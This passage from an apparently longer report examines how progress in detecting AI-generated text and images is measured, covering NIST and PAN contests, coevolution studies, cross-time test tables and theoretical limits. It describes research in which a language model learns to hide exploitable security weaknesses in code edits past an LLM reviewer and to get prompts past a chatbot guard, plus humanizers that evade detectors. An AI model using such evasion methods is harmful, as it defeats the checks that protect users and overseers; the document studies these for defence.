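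### Did NIST's detectors improve?

Iyer and colleagues pooled the AUCs of all entries in each round and compared the distributions. Round 3 had the largest share of scores close to 1, followed by round 2 and then round 1. They acknowledged that the test sets differed but took the pattern as a sign that detectors had generally improved.

The pattern could also arise without any improvement, because the later machine summaries may have been easier to detect. According to the report's lists, one generator team supplied 17 of the new entries in its second round. Each covered 45 topics instead of ten, so together they made up about half of the machine text in detector round 3. The detector entry that did well against seven generators and badly against four did well on this team's new entries and badly on two of its old ones. If the new entries were easier for detectors in general, the detectors'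 AUCs would have risen anyway.

The mix of detectors changed too. Five of the eleven teams had left by round 3, including two strong ones with AUCs above 0.98 against GPT-4 in round 1. The uneven number of entries per team is a bigger problem. The busiest team made 14 of the 50 entries in round 1, but one team made 92 of the 161 in round 3, so the round-3 distribution mostly reflects variations on that team's work.

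Teams could also learn from the test itself, because they saw their scores after each upload and could then submit another version. They weren't given the correct labels, but a team with 92 attempts can find out which changes raise its score. The test sets also overlapped, since round 2 included all of round 1's texts and round 3 reused the 270 summaries that generator teams had contributed to round 2.

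One team provides cleaner evidence because it made exactly one entry in each round. Against GPT-4, its AUC rose from 0.938 in round 1 to 0.997 in round 3, and its Brier score on human texts improved from 0.074 to 0.006. The round-3 test covered more topics, but the generator was the same, so this detector very probably improved. Across all the teams, results against GPT-4 were mixed. The best entry already had an AUC of 1.000 in round 1, which left no room for improvement, and one round-3 entry scored only 0.464.

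Some detectors improved, but the pooled scores can't show by how much or whether most did. Running the round-1 detectors on the round-3 texts would have separated the effect of better detectors from the effect of easier texts.

### Builders and breakers

Since 2024, PAN, a series of workshops on text forensics, has run a similar contest called Voight-Kampff with ELOQUENT, a group that tests language models. PAN's participants build detectors, and ELOQUENT's try to fool them with machine-written texts. The first edition drew 30 submissions from PAN's participants and four from ELOQUENT's, according to *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Authorship Verification* (2024), a set of slides by Webis, a research network that helps organise PAN.

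Within one year, the breakers' texts work like a frozen attacker because they can't change once the detectors start to judge them, but both sides can respond the following year. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of PAN 2026* that the 2025 edition tested how well detectors coped with unknown alterations meant to hide the signs of machine writing, and that the 2026 edition would continue this work. PAN participants submit software instead of answers, so the organisers can run a detector on texts that its developers have never seen.

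Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, report that the breakers' best "fool rate" rose from 0.049 in 2024 to 0.654 in 2025. The fool rate is roughly the share of a breaker's texts that detectors take for human writing. In 2024, only one of the four breaker submissions beat unaltered text from GPT-3.5. The same generators were available in both years, and Galat and Rizoiu attribute the rise to how the breakers prompted the models and processed their output. These figures are second-hand and come from contestants whose own entries took the top five places in 2026.

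The contest also became harder for detectors in 2025. In 2024 a detector received two texts, one human and one machine-written, and had to identify which was which. In 2025 it received one text and had to decide whether a human or a machine had written it, according to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025). A detector can solve the paired task by ranking the two texts, but to classify a single text it also needs a good threshold.

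By a rough calculation, the change from pairs to single texts could alone have raised the fool rate from 0.049 to between 0.12 and 0.5, depending on the thresholds. Suppose a detector's scores for human and machine texts follow two bell curves of equal width, and it picks the wrong text in 4.9% of pairs (an AUC of 0.951). Given single texts, it would miss about 12% of the machine-written ones if it also wrongly flagged 12% of the human ones, and about half if it had to keep false alarms down to 1%.

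The 2025 figure is higher than that whole range, so the texts probably did become much harder to detect, though not by the factor of 13 that the raw scores suggest. Part of the increase may have other causes. There were only four breaker submissions in 2024, and more attempts might have produced a better method. It is also unclear whether the same detectors judged both years' texts. Galat and Rizoiu describe the 2024 figure as a score against the 2025 detectors, which would mean that somebody ran the older texts again.

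Even with these doubts, the result weakens a common assumption in tests of synthetic media, that fakes can be sorted by their generator's release date because each generator's output has a fixed level of difficulty for detectors. In this contest, people found ways to get much more evasive text out of existing models, so a detector that does well on a generator's ordinary output may still fail against a skilled user of it.

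### Adding prompters

NIST's February 2026 evaluation plan for its next contest adds a third role, the prompter, who writes instructions for the generator teams' systems but does not write the text being tested (NIST, 2026). For each topic, prompters write one set of prompts for an accurate account and another for a misleading account that the public would find believable. If several prompters work with the same generator, the results could show how much a detector's failures depend on the model and how much on the person using it.

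Detectors must score how likely a text is to be machine-written and also predict what proportion of the public would believe its main message. NIST plans to check these predictions against human judgements. This brings the definition of a successful attack closer to what a propagandist wants, because a text that gets past a detector but convinces nobody is of little use to them.

The plan also deals with some of the pilot's weaknesses. Generator and detector teams must finish training and tuning before they submit their software, which NIST will run on its own servers. The test texts will stay secret throughout, and NIST will limit the number of submissions, allowing three for each prompter. These rules should prevent one team from making 92 attempts on the same test.

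NIST has described success for a generator in two ways. The February plan asks for an AUC close to 0.5 and gives less value to pushing it far below 0.5, on the grounds that machine text scoring as more human than real human writing reflects a quirk of the detector, not good writing. The challenge's web page, NIST's *GenAI* (2026), counts any AUC of 0.5 or less as a success. The February rule makes sense for a test of writing quality, but a spammer or propagandist would be just as happy with an AUC of 0.1, at least until the defender noticed and reversed the scores.

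The contest is behind schedule. Under the February plan, the second phase was due to end on 30 October 2026, but in October NIST still listed the opening of trial submissions as upcoming.

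## Comparing detectors and attackers from different years

NIST's pooled scores couldn't show whether its detectors had improved, because the texts had changed too. In 1973, Leigh Van Valen found a similar puzzle in extinction records for a wide range of organisms. Each group of species died out at a constant rate, though one might expect species to become harder to wipe out as they accumulated useful adaptations.

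Van Valen explained this by pointing out that much of a species' environment consists of other species. If antelopes become faster, lions go hungry until they become faster too. Both species have then improved, but neither does better against the other. He compared them to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, and the idea became known as the Red Queen hypothesis.

*Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) applies the argument to computer programs that researchers breed against each other. Each program is scored against opponents of its own generation, so the opponents change along with the programs. A steady score could mean that both sides are improving, that they are repeatedly returning to earlier strategies, or that they are drifting at random. Cartlidge and Bullock call graphs of such scores over time "effectively meaningless". A graph of a spam filter's scores against each year's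 spam has the same defect.

### Rows, columns and the diagonal

Unlike living animals, stored programs can be tested against their opponents' ancestors. Cliff and Miller did this in 1995 while breeding simulated pursuers and evaders. At the end of a run, they tested the best individual from each generation against the best opponent from the same generation and from every earlier one. Nolfi and Floreano went on to test every generation against every other, including opponents from later generations, which gives a full square table of results.

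The same square table works for detectors, with detectors from each date in the rows and attackers from each date in the columns. The invented cross-time table below shows the share of attacks caught.

| | 2025 attacks | 2026 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 detector | 90% | 60% |
| 2026 detector | 97% | 90% |

Each row of the table shows how one detector performs as the attacks change, and each column shows how different detectors perform on the same attacks. The 2025 detector's catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, and the new attacks must have caused the drop because the detector is the same. On the 2026 attacks, the catch rate rises from 60% to 90% because of the new detector.

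The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, holds the scores for detectors and attackers from the same year. Both scores are 90%, so anyone who saw only those two figures would conclude that nothing had changed. The poster for Bader-Natal and Pollack's paper *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution* gives the general rule that two cells are comparable only if one side is the same in both.

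Most detector studies fill only part of a table whose rows are detectors from different years and whose columns are attacks from different years. The Community Notes study ran fixed image detectors on three years of posts, which fills part of a row for each detector. BitMind's three dated versions were tested on one set of images, which fills part of a column. Tests of commercial spam filters use current products and current mail, so they fill the diagonal.

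The cells are comparable only if the detectors also have similar false positive rates. If the 2026 detector catches more attacks only because it flags more of everything, the column shows an improvement that an operator could already have had by lowering the 2025 detector's threshold. A tester can avoid this by setting each detector's threshold to give the same false positive rate, and by reporting how that rate changes on legitimate items from other years.

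### How much each side contributed

In the example, the catch rate stayed at 90% because two changes cancelled out. The size of each change can depend on which of the two paths you take from the top left cell to the bottom right one.

If the detector changes first, its detection rate on the 2025 attacks rises from 90% to 97%, a gain of 7 points, and the new attacks then bring the rate back down to 90%. If the attackers change first, the old detector's rate falls from 90% to 60%, and the new detector then recovers all 30 points. The detector's contribution is therefore either 7 points or 30, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders gives 18.5 points for the detector and minus 18.5 for the attackers.

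In general, if *c*(*i*, *j*) is the catch rate of detector *i* on attacks *j*, and 1 and 2 are the two dates, then

detector's share = ½ [*c*(2,1) − *c*(1,1)] + ½ [*c*(2,2) − *c*(1,2)]

attackers' share = ½ [*c*(1,2) − *c*(1,1)] + ½ [*c*(2,2) − *c*(2,1)]

The two shares always add up to the change along the diagonal. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. It is a reasonable convention, but we can't establish by measurement that 18.5 is the true figure.

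The order matters because the new detector's advantage depends on the attacks it faces. The advantage is 7 percentage points on old attacks and 30 on new ones. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because the 2025 detector already caught 90% of the old attacks and no successor could gain more than 10 points on them.

The split looks quite different when measured in misses. The old detector misses 10% of the 2025 attacks and the new one misses 3%, a cut of 70%. On the 2026 attacks, misses fall from 40% to 10%, a cut of 75%. Switching from the 2025 to the 2026 attacks multiplies misses by 4 for the old detector and by 3.3 for the new one. On this scale the order hardly matters, and each side's improvement is large. Most of the gap between the 7-point and 30-point gains comes from counting in percentage points when detection rates are near 100%. A tester who publishes all four results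 lets readers choose their own scale.

### A full table from code security

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) filled in a table like this for software that reviews code changes. Their attacker is a language model that edits a real web application. The edit must complete an ordinary programming task while hiding a security weakness. It counts only if the application still builds and passes its tests and a real exploit works on it. The detector, another language model, reads the edit and judges whether it is safe. The two models trained against each other for 1,000 rounds, and the team saved versions of both along the way.

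Both the attacker and the detector improved a great deal over the 1,000 rounds of training, although results from the same stage didn't show it. Detectors missed about 14% of the working attacks from attackers at the same stage, with no trend over the rounds. Late detectors missed about 5% of attacks from early attackers, while early detectors missed 38% of attacks from late ones.

These figures are averages over groups of cells, so they allow only a rough split. By that split, the detector's improvement was worth 9 points against early attackers and 24 against late ones, or 16.5 on average. Pahwa and colleagues also checked whether a fixed strength for each detector and each attacker could explain every cell. It explained much of the table, but the leftover variation was six times what chance would produce. Some detectors may have specialised in particular attackers, but the team warns that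 miss rates near zero have little room to fall, which would create some leftover variation anyway.

The same training method produced a guard for chatbots, which blocks prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The guard learned to stop newer attacks and could still stop most older ones. In the row for the final guard, 5.1% of prompts got through from the attacker a quarter of the way through training, 6.4% from the attacker halfway through and 9.3% from the final attacker. In the column for the final attacker, 38.2% of prompts got past the quarter-trained guard, 31.5% got past the half-trained guard and 9.3% got past the final guard.

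### Scores that nobody should subtract

Pahwa and colleagues also tested their code detector against an unfamiliar attacker from a separate training run. The detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad items caught and the share of good items passed, was 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler detector trained only on public examples of past weaknesses had scored 59.3% on the standard test set.

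Pahwa and colleagues decline to say that the new detector was three points better, because "a difference across two sets is uninterpretable". The two scores, 62.3% and 59.3%, come from different detectors tested on different edits, so they would share neither a row nor a column in a cross-time table. The outside attacker's edits might have been easier or harder to judge than the standard ones. A fair comparison would test both detectors on the same attacks and the same harmless edits.

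On the standard set itself, subtraction is legitimate. The set came from four applications on which none of the detectors had trained.

| How the detector trained | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On public examples only | 59.3% |
| Also against an attacker that never changed | 60.8% |
| Also against an attacker that kept adapting | 64.8% |

Practice against a frozen attacker produced a gain of 1.5 points, compared with 5.5 points against an adapting one. Nearly three-quarters of the larger gain therefore depended on the attacker adapting, though the paper's conclusion that the gain "vanishes against a frozen opponent" is slightly too strong. The team also points out that a detector's training score keeps rising if the attacker stops improving. A company that trained its filter against last year's spam generator could therefore see its internal scores rise for months while its protection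 against live spam barely changed.

### Going round in circles

In the examples so far, the newer detector was better on both old and new attacks. But attackers may have only a few good tricks and rotate them. Suppose phishers use links in year 1, attachments in year 2 and links again in year 3. Each year's detector trains on that year's mail and catches 90% of attacks that use that year's trick, but only 40% of attacks that use the other.

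| | Year 1 attacks (links) | Year 2 attacks (attachments) | Year 3 attacks (links) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 detector | 90% | 40% | 90% |
| Year 2 detector | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Year 3 detector | 90% | 40% | 90% |

The diagonal is flat at 90%, as before. A tester in year 2 who ran the old and new detectors only on that year's mail would see a jump from 40% to 90% and report great progress. But on year 1's mail, the new detector is 50 points worse than the old one. The two differences average to zero, which is correct because the year 3 detector is the same as the year 1 detector. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammers and filters cycled in much this way.

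Real cycles are rarely so regular. Cartlidge and Bullock bred two populations of 20 players for rock–paper–scissors, a game with no best move. Each player had a fixed probability of choosing each move, and more successful players had more offspring. When one population came to favour rock, the other shifted towards paper, then the first shifted towards scissors, and the other towards rock. A full cycle took about 40 generations. Cliff and Miller had predicted that cycling would appear as diagonal stripes in the table of results, and the stripes were clear after Cartlidge and Bullock blurred the picture to remove noise.

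When the cycles were irregular, the stripes disappeared and the table became a patchwork of rectangles that Cartlidge and Bullock call tartan. Random drift produced the same kind of pattern. The two researchers looked through 22 tables that others had published and found ten tartan ones, eight that showed progress, four that showed no progress, and none with regular stripes. Some researchers had read tartan as evidence of cycling, but they would have needed to check what the players were doing, since drift can also produce it. For a spam filter, that means recording which tricks the messages use as well as how many get through.

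Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, suggest a more local check, which is to look for places where a newer individual loses to an opponent its ancestor could beat. This means the lineage has lost an ability. In a cross-time table of detectors, it appears as a drop from one row to the next in a column, but small samples also produce such drops by chance. Each cell in Pahwa and colleagues' table covers 120 attacks, so its margin of error is 4 to 9 points. They calculated that noise alone would make about 14 of 15 pairs of versions appear to change order somewhere in the table.

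### Parasites from the freezer and the pond

Some organisms survive storage, so biologists can also test opponents from different dates against each other. They call the gap between the dates the time shift. *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, by Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, compares two of these experiments. The parasite corresponds to the attacker and the host to the detector.

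Buckling and Rainey (2002) grew a species of bacteria together with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and regularly transferred the mixture to fresh food. Because freezing preserves these microbes, they could expose bacteria from one date to phages from earlier, the same and later dates. Phages from two transfers earlier, or about 14 bacterial generations, infected fewer bacteria than phages from the same date, and phages from two transfers later infected more. Later phages also did better over gaps of tens of transfers.

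Decaestecker and colleagues (2007) studied water fleas and the bacteria that infect them from a period of about 30 years, using samples preserved in the mud at the bottom of a pond. Both species have dormant forms that sink and stay buried, and deeper mud is older. The parasites were better at infecting hosts of their own time than hosts from earlier or later years.

Gandon and colleagues explain the difference with two kinds of coevolution. In an arms race, which fits the phages, both sides keep accumulating improvements, so a parasite does better against hosts from further in its past. In the other kind, which fits the pond parasites, parasites specialise in the most common type of host. That type then becomes rare, another becomes common, and the parasites adapt to the new one. Because old types eventually become common again, the parasites' success rises and falls as the time shift grows.

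For the simplest cycle, with two types on each side, the parasite's average success at a time shift of *D* is

success = ½ + *a* cos(*C* − 2π*D*/*T*)

where *T* is the length of the cycle, *C* measures how far the parasites lag behind the hosts and *a* depends on how strongly both sides fluctuate. (The full formula has another factor, which shrinks the swings if each sample mixes material from a long period.) The table uses *a* = 0.09 and a lag of an eighth of a cycle, or *C* = π/4.

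| When the parasite lived, relative to the host | Success |
|---|---|
| Half a cycle earlier | 44% |
| An eighth of a cycle earlier | 50% |
| Same time | 56% |
| An eighth of a cycle later | 59% |
| Half a cycle later | 44% |
| A full cycle later | 56% |

Success rises from 50% to 59% between an eighth of a cycle earlier and an eighth of a cycle later, as it would in an arms race. Over a short enough period, cycling therefore looks like progress, and only longer time shifts can reveal it. Samples exactly one cycle apart, however, would show no change. Fawcett noticed in 2003 that some spam topics return every Christmas, so comparing only December mail from different years would miss that cycle.

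The model also gives some information about which side adapts faster. In it, parasites do best against hosts of their own time only if they lag by less than a quarter of a cycle. Gandon and colleagues therefore conclude that the pond parasites could evolve faster than the water fleas, or were under stronger pressure to. By the same reasoning, if phishing emails worked best against filters of their own date, phishers would probably be following the filters closely.

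Gandon and colleagues also describe a patient with chronic hepatitis C whose immune system caught up with a recent strain of the virus but no longer recognised the original. Other researchers had tested the patient's stored blood against stored virus from different years. Blood from 1990 could not neutralise the virus from 1990 or from 1977. Blood taken a year later neutralised the 1990 virus but still not the 1977 one. This is only one patient, but retrained software can fail in the same way if its developers drop old examples to make room for new ones.

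### Progress against whom?

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compares four methods of breeding simulated predators and prey. It describes three kinds of progress that Thomas Miconi distinguished and gives ways of measuring each.

| Kind of progress | Meaning | Test for a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Better against current opponents | Old and new versions on this year's attacks |
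| Historical | Better against past opponents too | Old and new versions on every stored year |
| Global | Better against all possible opponents | Old and new versions on attacks from elsewhere, or from later years |

No test can include every possible opponent, so researchers estimate global progress by testing individuals against opponents they did not evolve against. They can repeat the whole breeding process several times and set the winners of one run against opponents from another, or they can test individuals against opponents from later generations of the same run. For detectors, the equivalents would be attacks that criminals developed against a different company's product, and attacks collected after a detector was finished.

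Historical progress does not guarantee global progress. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano bred some predators and prey against only the latest champion, and others against all earlier champions as well. The second group improved more reliably against their ancestors' opponents, but in some circumstances they lost to individuals from the first group. Similarly, a company that trains its detector on every attack it has stored may do very well against those attacks and still struggle with unfamiliar ones.

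Pahwa and colleagues tested their chatbot attacker against both an outside guard and one from its own training run. The attacker got past WildGuard, a published guard that took no part in the training, 12.4% of the time at the start of training and 27.8% at the end. This is fairly good evidence of global progress, because the attacker had no chance to adapt to WildGuard's weaknesses. Its 9.3% success rate against the final guard from its own training run is harder to interpret, because that guard was trained against it.

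### Champions and everyone else

Cliff and Miller tested only the best individual of each generation. Bader-Natal and Pollack object that "best" has several reasonable definitions and that the champions give little information about the rest of the population, which may be getting worse while its champion still does well.

Their alternative is to test every individual on one side against every individual on the other and average the results. They then test the newest population and the oldest stored one against each stored population of opponents. The newest scores 1 for each opposing population against which it does better than the oldest, 0 for a tie and −1 if it does worse, and its performance is the average of these scores. In the 2025–2026 example, the new detector does better in both columns and scores 1. In the example with links and attachments, the year 2 detector does better in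 one column and worse in the other, so it scores 0. The measure ignores the size of the differences, but it distinguishes these two cases, which have identical diagonals.

In security, the typical detector can matter more than the best one. If the leading spam filter improves and the other ten don't, most users may be no safer, and spammers can concentrate on customers of the weaker filters. An average over products would show this, unlike a comparison of each year's best. Similarly, the hardest attack of the year may be a research demonstration that few criminals use.

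Testing every month's detectors against every month's attackers takes many tests. Monthly versions over five years give a table of 60 rows and 60 columns, or 3,600 cells. With eleven filters and ten spam campaigns in each month, each cell needs 110 tests, or 396,000 in all. Bader-Natal and Pollack suggest keeping only a recent window of versions, or only every few generations. Keeping every third month leaves 400 cells, a ninth of the work. Miconi and Channon sampled every tenth generation of a 500-generation run, which cut the work by a factor of 100 and made long-term trends easier to see.

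### Why one rating is not enough

It would be simpler to give each detector and each attacker a single number. The Elo system, familiar from chess, does this. If two opponents have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means a 91% chance of winning. For a detector, "winning" means catching the attack.

Ratings sometimes fit well. In the 2025–2026 example, the best-fitting ratings have both sides gaining about 290 points in a year, and they reproduce all four catch rates to within about one percentage point. Under these ratings, the same-year catch rates (the diagonal) stay level because both sides gained equally.

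But Elo assumes that the stronger side is stronger against everybody. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. No set of ratings can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best Elo can do is rate all three equally and predict a 50% chance for every pairing, which is wrong by 40 percentage points each time. The first two years of the links-and-attachments example have the same problem. Both detectors average 65% over the two years' attacks, so their ratings would be equal and the predicted catch rate would be 65% for every pairing, although the real rates are 90% or 40%.

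A rating also depends on which opponents took part. In that example, a detector trained on links would earn a high rating in a year when most attacks used links, and a low one the year after. Ratings from contemporary contests also have the Red Queen problem. If newcomers enter at the average rating and meet only opponents of their own date, the average never moves, however much everyone improves. Pahwa and colleagues use Elo during training to help decide which versions to train side by side and which to replace, and afterward to choose the detector to release. To measure progress, they use old opponents and outside ones.

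### What a laboratory has to keep

Nobody can fill in a cross-time table afterwards if the old material is gone.

| What to keep | Details that are easy to lose | What the laboratory can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated detectors | The threshold, block lists and any online service the detector consults | Fill that year's row |
| Dated attacks | The original item, the date it first appeared, and good items from the same period | Fill that year's column or measure false alarms |
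| Attackers' tools | The generator's version, prompts and scripts, and the detector the attacker practised against | Let old attackers respond to a new detector |

Attackers' tools are the easiest to overlook, but stored attacks alone give an incomplete answer. In the worked example, the 2026 detector caught 97% of the attacks from 2025. That figure is probably too high, because the attackers had never seen the detector and, with a little practice, might have got more than 3% of their attacks through using the same tools. Buckling and Rainey's phages could infect new bacteria after thawing, but a saved phishing email can't adapt to a new detector. A laboratory that keeps the tools can run a re-attack test for each cell and report the result alongside the figure for stored attacks.

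Companies continuously update the detectors they run online, and only they can save old versions, for example by keeping a copy each quarter. The same is true of online image generators, though a laboratory can store their output. An email filter may depend on the reputation of the sending server or on the page behind a link. If the laboratory didn't save that information, a filter tested on the message two years later would receive different inputs from the original filter.

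New detectors also tend to be trained on old attacks, which inflates the scores below the diagonal. A laboratory can prevent this by permanently withholding part of each year's collection from training. The withheld part has to be large enough to keep the margin of error small. At a catch rate of 90%, the margin is about 5 points either way with 120 attacks in a cell and about 2 with 1,000. Running every detector on the same items narrows the margin on the differences between them, because an unusually hard batch affects them all.

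## How far detection can go as fakes approach the real thing

A detector can do badly because it is poorly built, or because the fakes resemble genuine items too closely for any detector to do well. The difference between genuine and fake items limits how well any possible detector can do.

Take an invented website where every review is blunt, neutral or gushing, and a detector can see nothing else about it.

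| Kind of review | Share of human reviews | Share of AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 50% | 30% |
| Neutral | 30% | 30% |
| Gushing | 20% | 40% |

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two columns are. It is half the sum of the gaps, ignoring their signs. Here that is (20 + 0 + 20)/2 = 20 percentage points, so TV is 0.2. TV is 0 if the columns match and 1 if no kind of review appears in both.

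The best detector for this website calls gushing reviews AI and all others human. It is right about 80% of the human reviews and 40% of the AI ones, so it scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of each. In general,

best accuracy on a balanced test = ½ + TV/2

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains why no algorithm can beat this figure. The smaller shares in each row add up to 80%, which is how much the two columns overlap. Within the overlap, a detector has to pick one source and be wrong about the other, so it misclassifies half of that 80%, or 40% of all items. Better training can bring a detector up to this limit, but raising the limit requires more evidence about each item.

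### The ceiling on AUC

At any threshold, a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this to limit the area under the curve. If the true positive rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and never more than 1, then

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595.

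| TV | Best accuracy on a balanced test | Highest possible AUC | Most fakes caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters most to an operator who rarely meets a fake. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that catching 90% of AI text with 1% false positives requires a TV of at least 0.89, so the distributions of AI and human text can barely overlap.

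Even the best detector may fall short of the AUC ceiling. On the review website, the ceiling is 0.68, but the best possible AUC is 0.63.

### What a score shows about the distance

The formulas also give a lower bound on TV from a detector's measured performance. Accuracy *a* on a balanced test implies that TV is at least 2*a* − 1, and an AUC of *A* implies that it is at least 1 − √(2(1 − *A*)). Pavão's volunteers classified about 54% of difficult images correctly, so TV for those images is at least about 0.08 if half were fake. The image detector FOX had an average AUC of about 0.93, so TV for its own test set is at least about 0.63.

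Both figures are minimums, and people often mistake the lower one for an estimate. Judges could score 54% because the fakes are almost perfect, or because the fakes are easy to spot but the judges don't know what to look for. Garland (2026) similarly warns in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a classifier's failure to separate two kinds of text proves little unless there is reason to think the classifier is close to the best possible.

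A test of language models as detectors shows how wrong the inference can be. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to judge whether a document's prose came from a human or an AI, and likewise its ideas. On the same sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time, GPT-5.2, from 2025, 59%, and current frontier models 91%. On prose alone, GPT-4o's accuracy was 55% and that of Claude Fable 5.2 was 94%. If half the documents had AI prose, the first score implies a TV of at least 0.10 and the second at least 0.88. The documents hadn't changed, so anyone who concluded in 2024 that they were nearly indistinguishable would have been wrong. (Some of the gain could be spurious if the newer models had met the documents in training.)

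A high detection score can overstate how far fakes are from real items, because it also reflects any differences in camera quality or file history between the two groups in the test set.

### Do generators approach the real distribution?

In theory, the contest inside a GAN between the generator and its detector, called the discriminator, ends at a TV of zero. If *p* is the share of real items of some kind and *q* the share of generated ones, the best discriminator rates the chance that such an item is real at

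*p* / (*p* + *q*)

For a gushing review on the invented website, that is 0.2/0.6, or one in three. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proves that the generator does best only when its output has exactly the same distribution as the real data. The discriminator then outputs ½ for every input.

The proof assumes a perfect discriminator. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, notes that training in practice uses small batches of examples and networks of limited size. A discriminator trained this way that outputs ½ may be too weak to detect the remaining differences.

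*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) applies the argument to text. It argues that language models are trained to match human writing, so detection will work only until they get close enough. Sadasivan and colleagues offer some evidence that models are getting closer. They compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with human web text, and the estimated TV fell as the models grew. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Merging words this way can hide differences but can't create them, so the true distances may have been much larger and may not have shrunk at the same rate.

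GPT-2 was also trained only to predict text. Developers now train their models further to give answers that people find helpful, which don't have to read like something a randomly chosen person would write, so the models can develop a recognisable style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) studied that style with seven detectors, of which the commercial product Pangram had the best overall accuracy score, 0.982. Makers of image generators likewise have little reason to reproduce the bad lighting and dull faces of ordinary photographs.

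Attackers have a reason to make fakes more like the real thing, but only enough to get past the detector in use. A phisher whose messages already pass the filter gains nothing by making them statistically identical to genuine ones. Fakes could therefore become indistinguishable from the real thing, but neither side's incentives guarantee it.

### More text from the same source

The bounds apply to whatever the detector gets to examine, which need not be a single message. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that a detector can often collect many texts from one source, such as the posts of a suspected bot. The TV between two collections grows with their size and approaches 1, unless the human and AI distributions are identical. They put the number of texts needed to reach a given AUC at the order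 of

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC))

Suppose a detector judges each text correctly 55% of the time, the best possible accuracy at a TV of 0.1, and decides about an account by majority vote over its texts. The table shows how many independent texts per account it needs to classify 95% of accounts correctly.

| TV for one text | Accuracy on one text | Texts needed for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | about 65 |
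| 0.1 | 55% | about 270 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | about 27,000 |

When each text provides only weak evidence, halving the total variation distance (TV) roughly quadruples the number of texts needed for detection. If instead one AI text in ten contained a phrase that no human ever uses, TV would also be 0.1, but 22 texts would be enough.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple detector's AUC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. The theory predicts a smaller gain. If the detector's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a second independent text would raise the AUC to only about 0.81. The detector probably made poor use of single texts, which would explain part of the gain.

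The texts must also come from one source, and the defender must know that they do. Chakraborty and colleagues show that related texts, such as several posts on one topic, add less information than independent ones. If an operator spreads a campaign over hundreds of accounts that each post twice, the defender has to work out which posts belong together. A mail provider that sees thousands of similar messages can do this much more easily than a teacher with one essay.

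### What detectors of AI text achieve now

Independent tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that the best commercial detectors rarely flag human writing, but they disagree widely about how much AI text the detectors miss.

False positives are easiest to measure on text from before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran detectors on web pages archived between 2019 and 2021 and counted every flag as an error. The detection company Pangram gave the team research credits but had no say in the study. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts and on versions rewritten by language models. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human texts from a public benchmark and 200 new texts generated by three recent models. *Why AI Detection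 Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) used abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and ran AI rewrites through a "humanizer", software that disguises machine-written text.

| Detector and test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram's open model, web pages | 4.5% of English pages, 28.5% of bilingual pages | 28% in English and 64% in other languages, on benchmarks |
| Pangram 4, web pages | 2 of 20,100 | 29% in languages other than English, on a benchmark |
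| Pangram, scientific abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 26.5% to 45.2% of AI rewrites, depending on the field |
| Pangram and GPTZero, benchmark texts | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Pangram and GPTZero, abstracts from 2013–15 | none | over 96% of AI rewrites after a humanizer |

The more effort someone puts into disguising AI text, the more of it a detector misses, from none of the plain output to nearly all of the text run through a humanizer. That effort doesn't change how often the detector flags human writing, so a vendor can truthfully advertise a very low false positive rate for a product that misses almost every disguised text.

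A detection threshold can also transfer poorly to new text. Visokay and colleagues set the open model to flag 1% of human text on benchmarks, but it flagged several times that share on real web pages, apparently because site templates triggered it. If 1% of English pages were machine-written, about one in seven flagged pages would be machine-written.

An earlier comparison, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), found a similar gap between products, with only Pangram able to keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to a 2025 summary of the paper by BFI, the University of Chicago's economics institute. All three commercial products in the study lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the university's business school. The theory predicts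 this, because a short passage contains less evidence.

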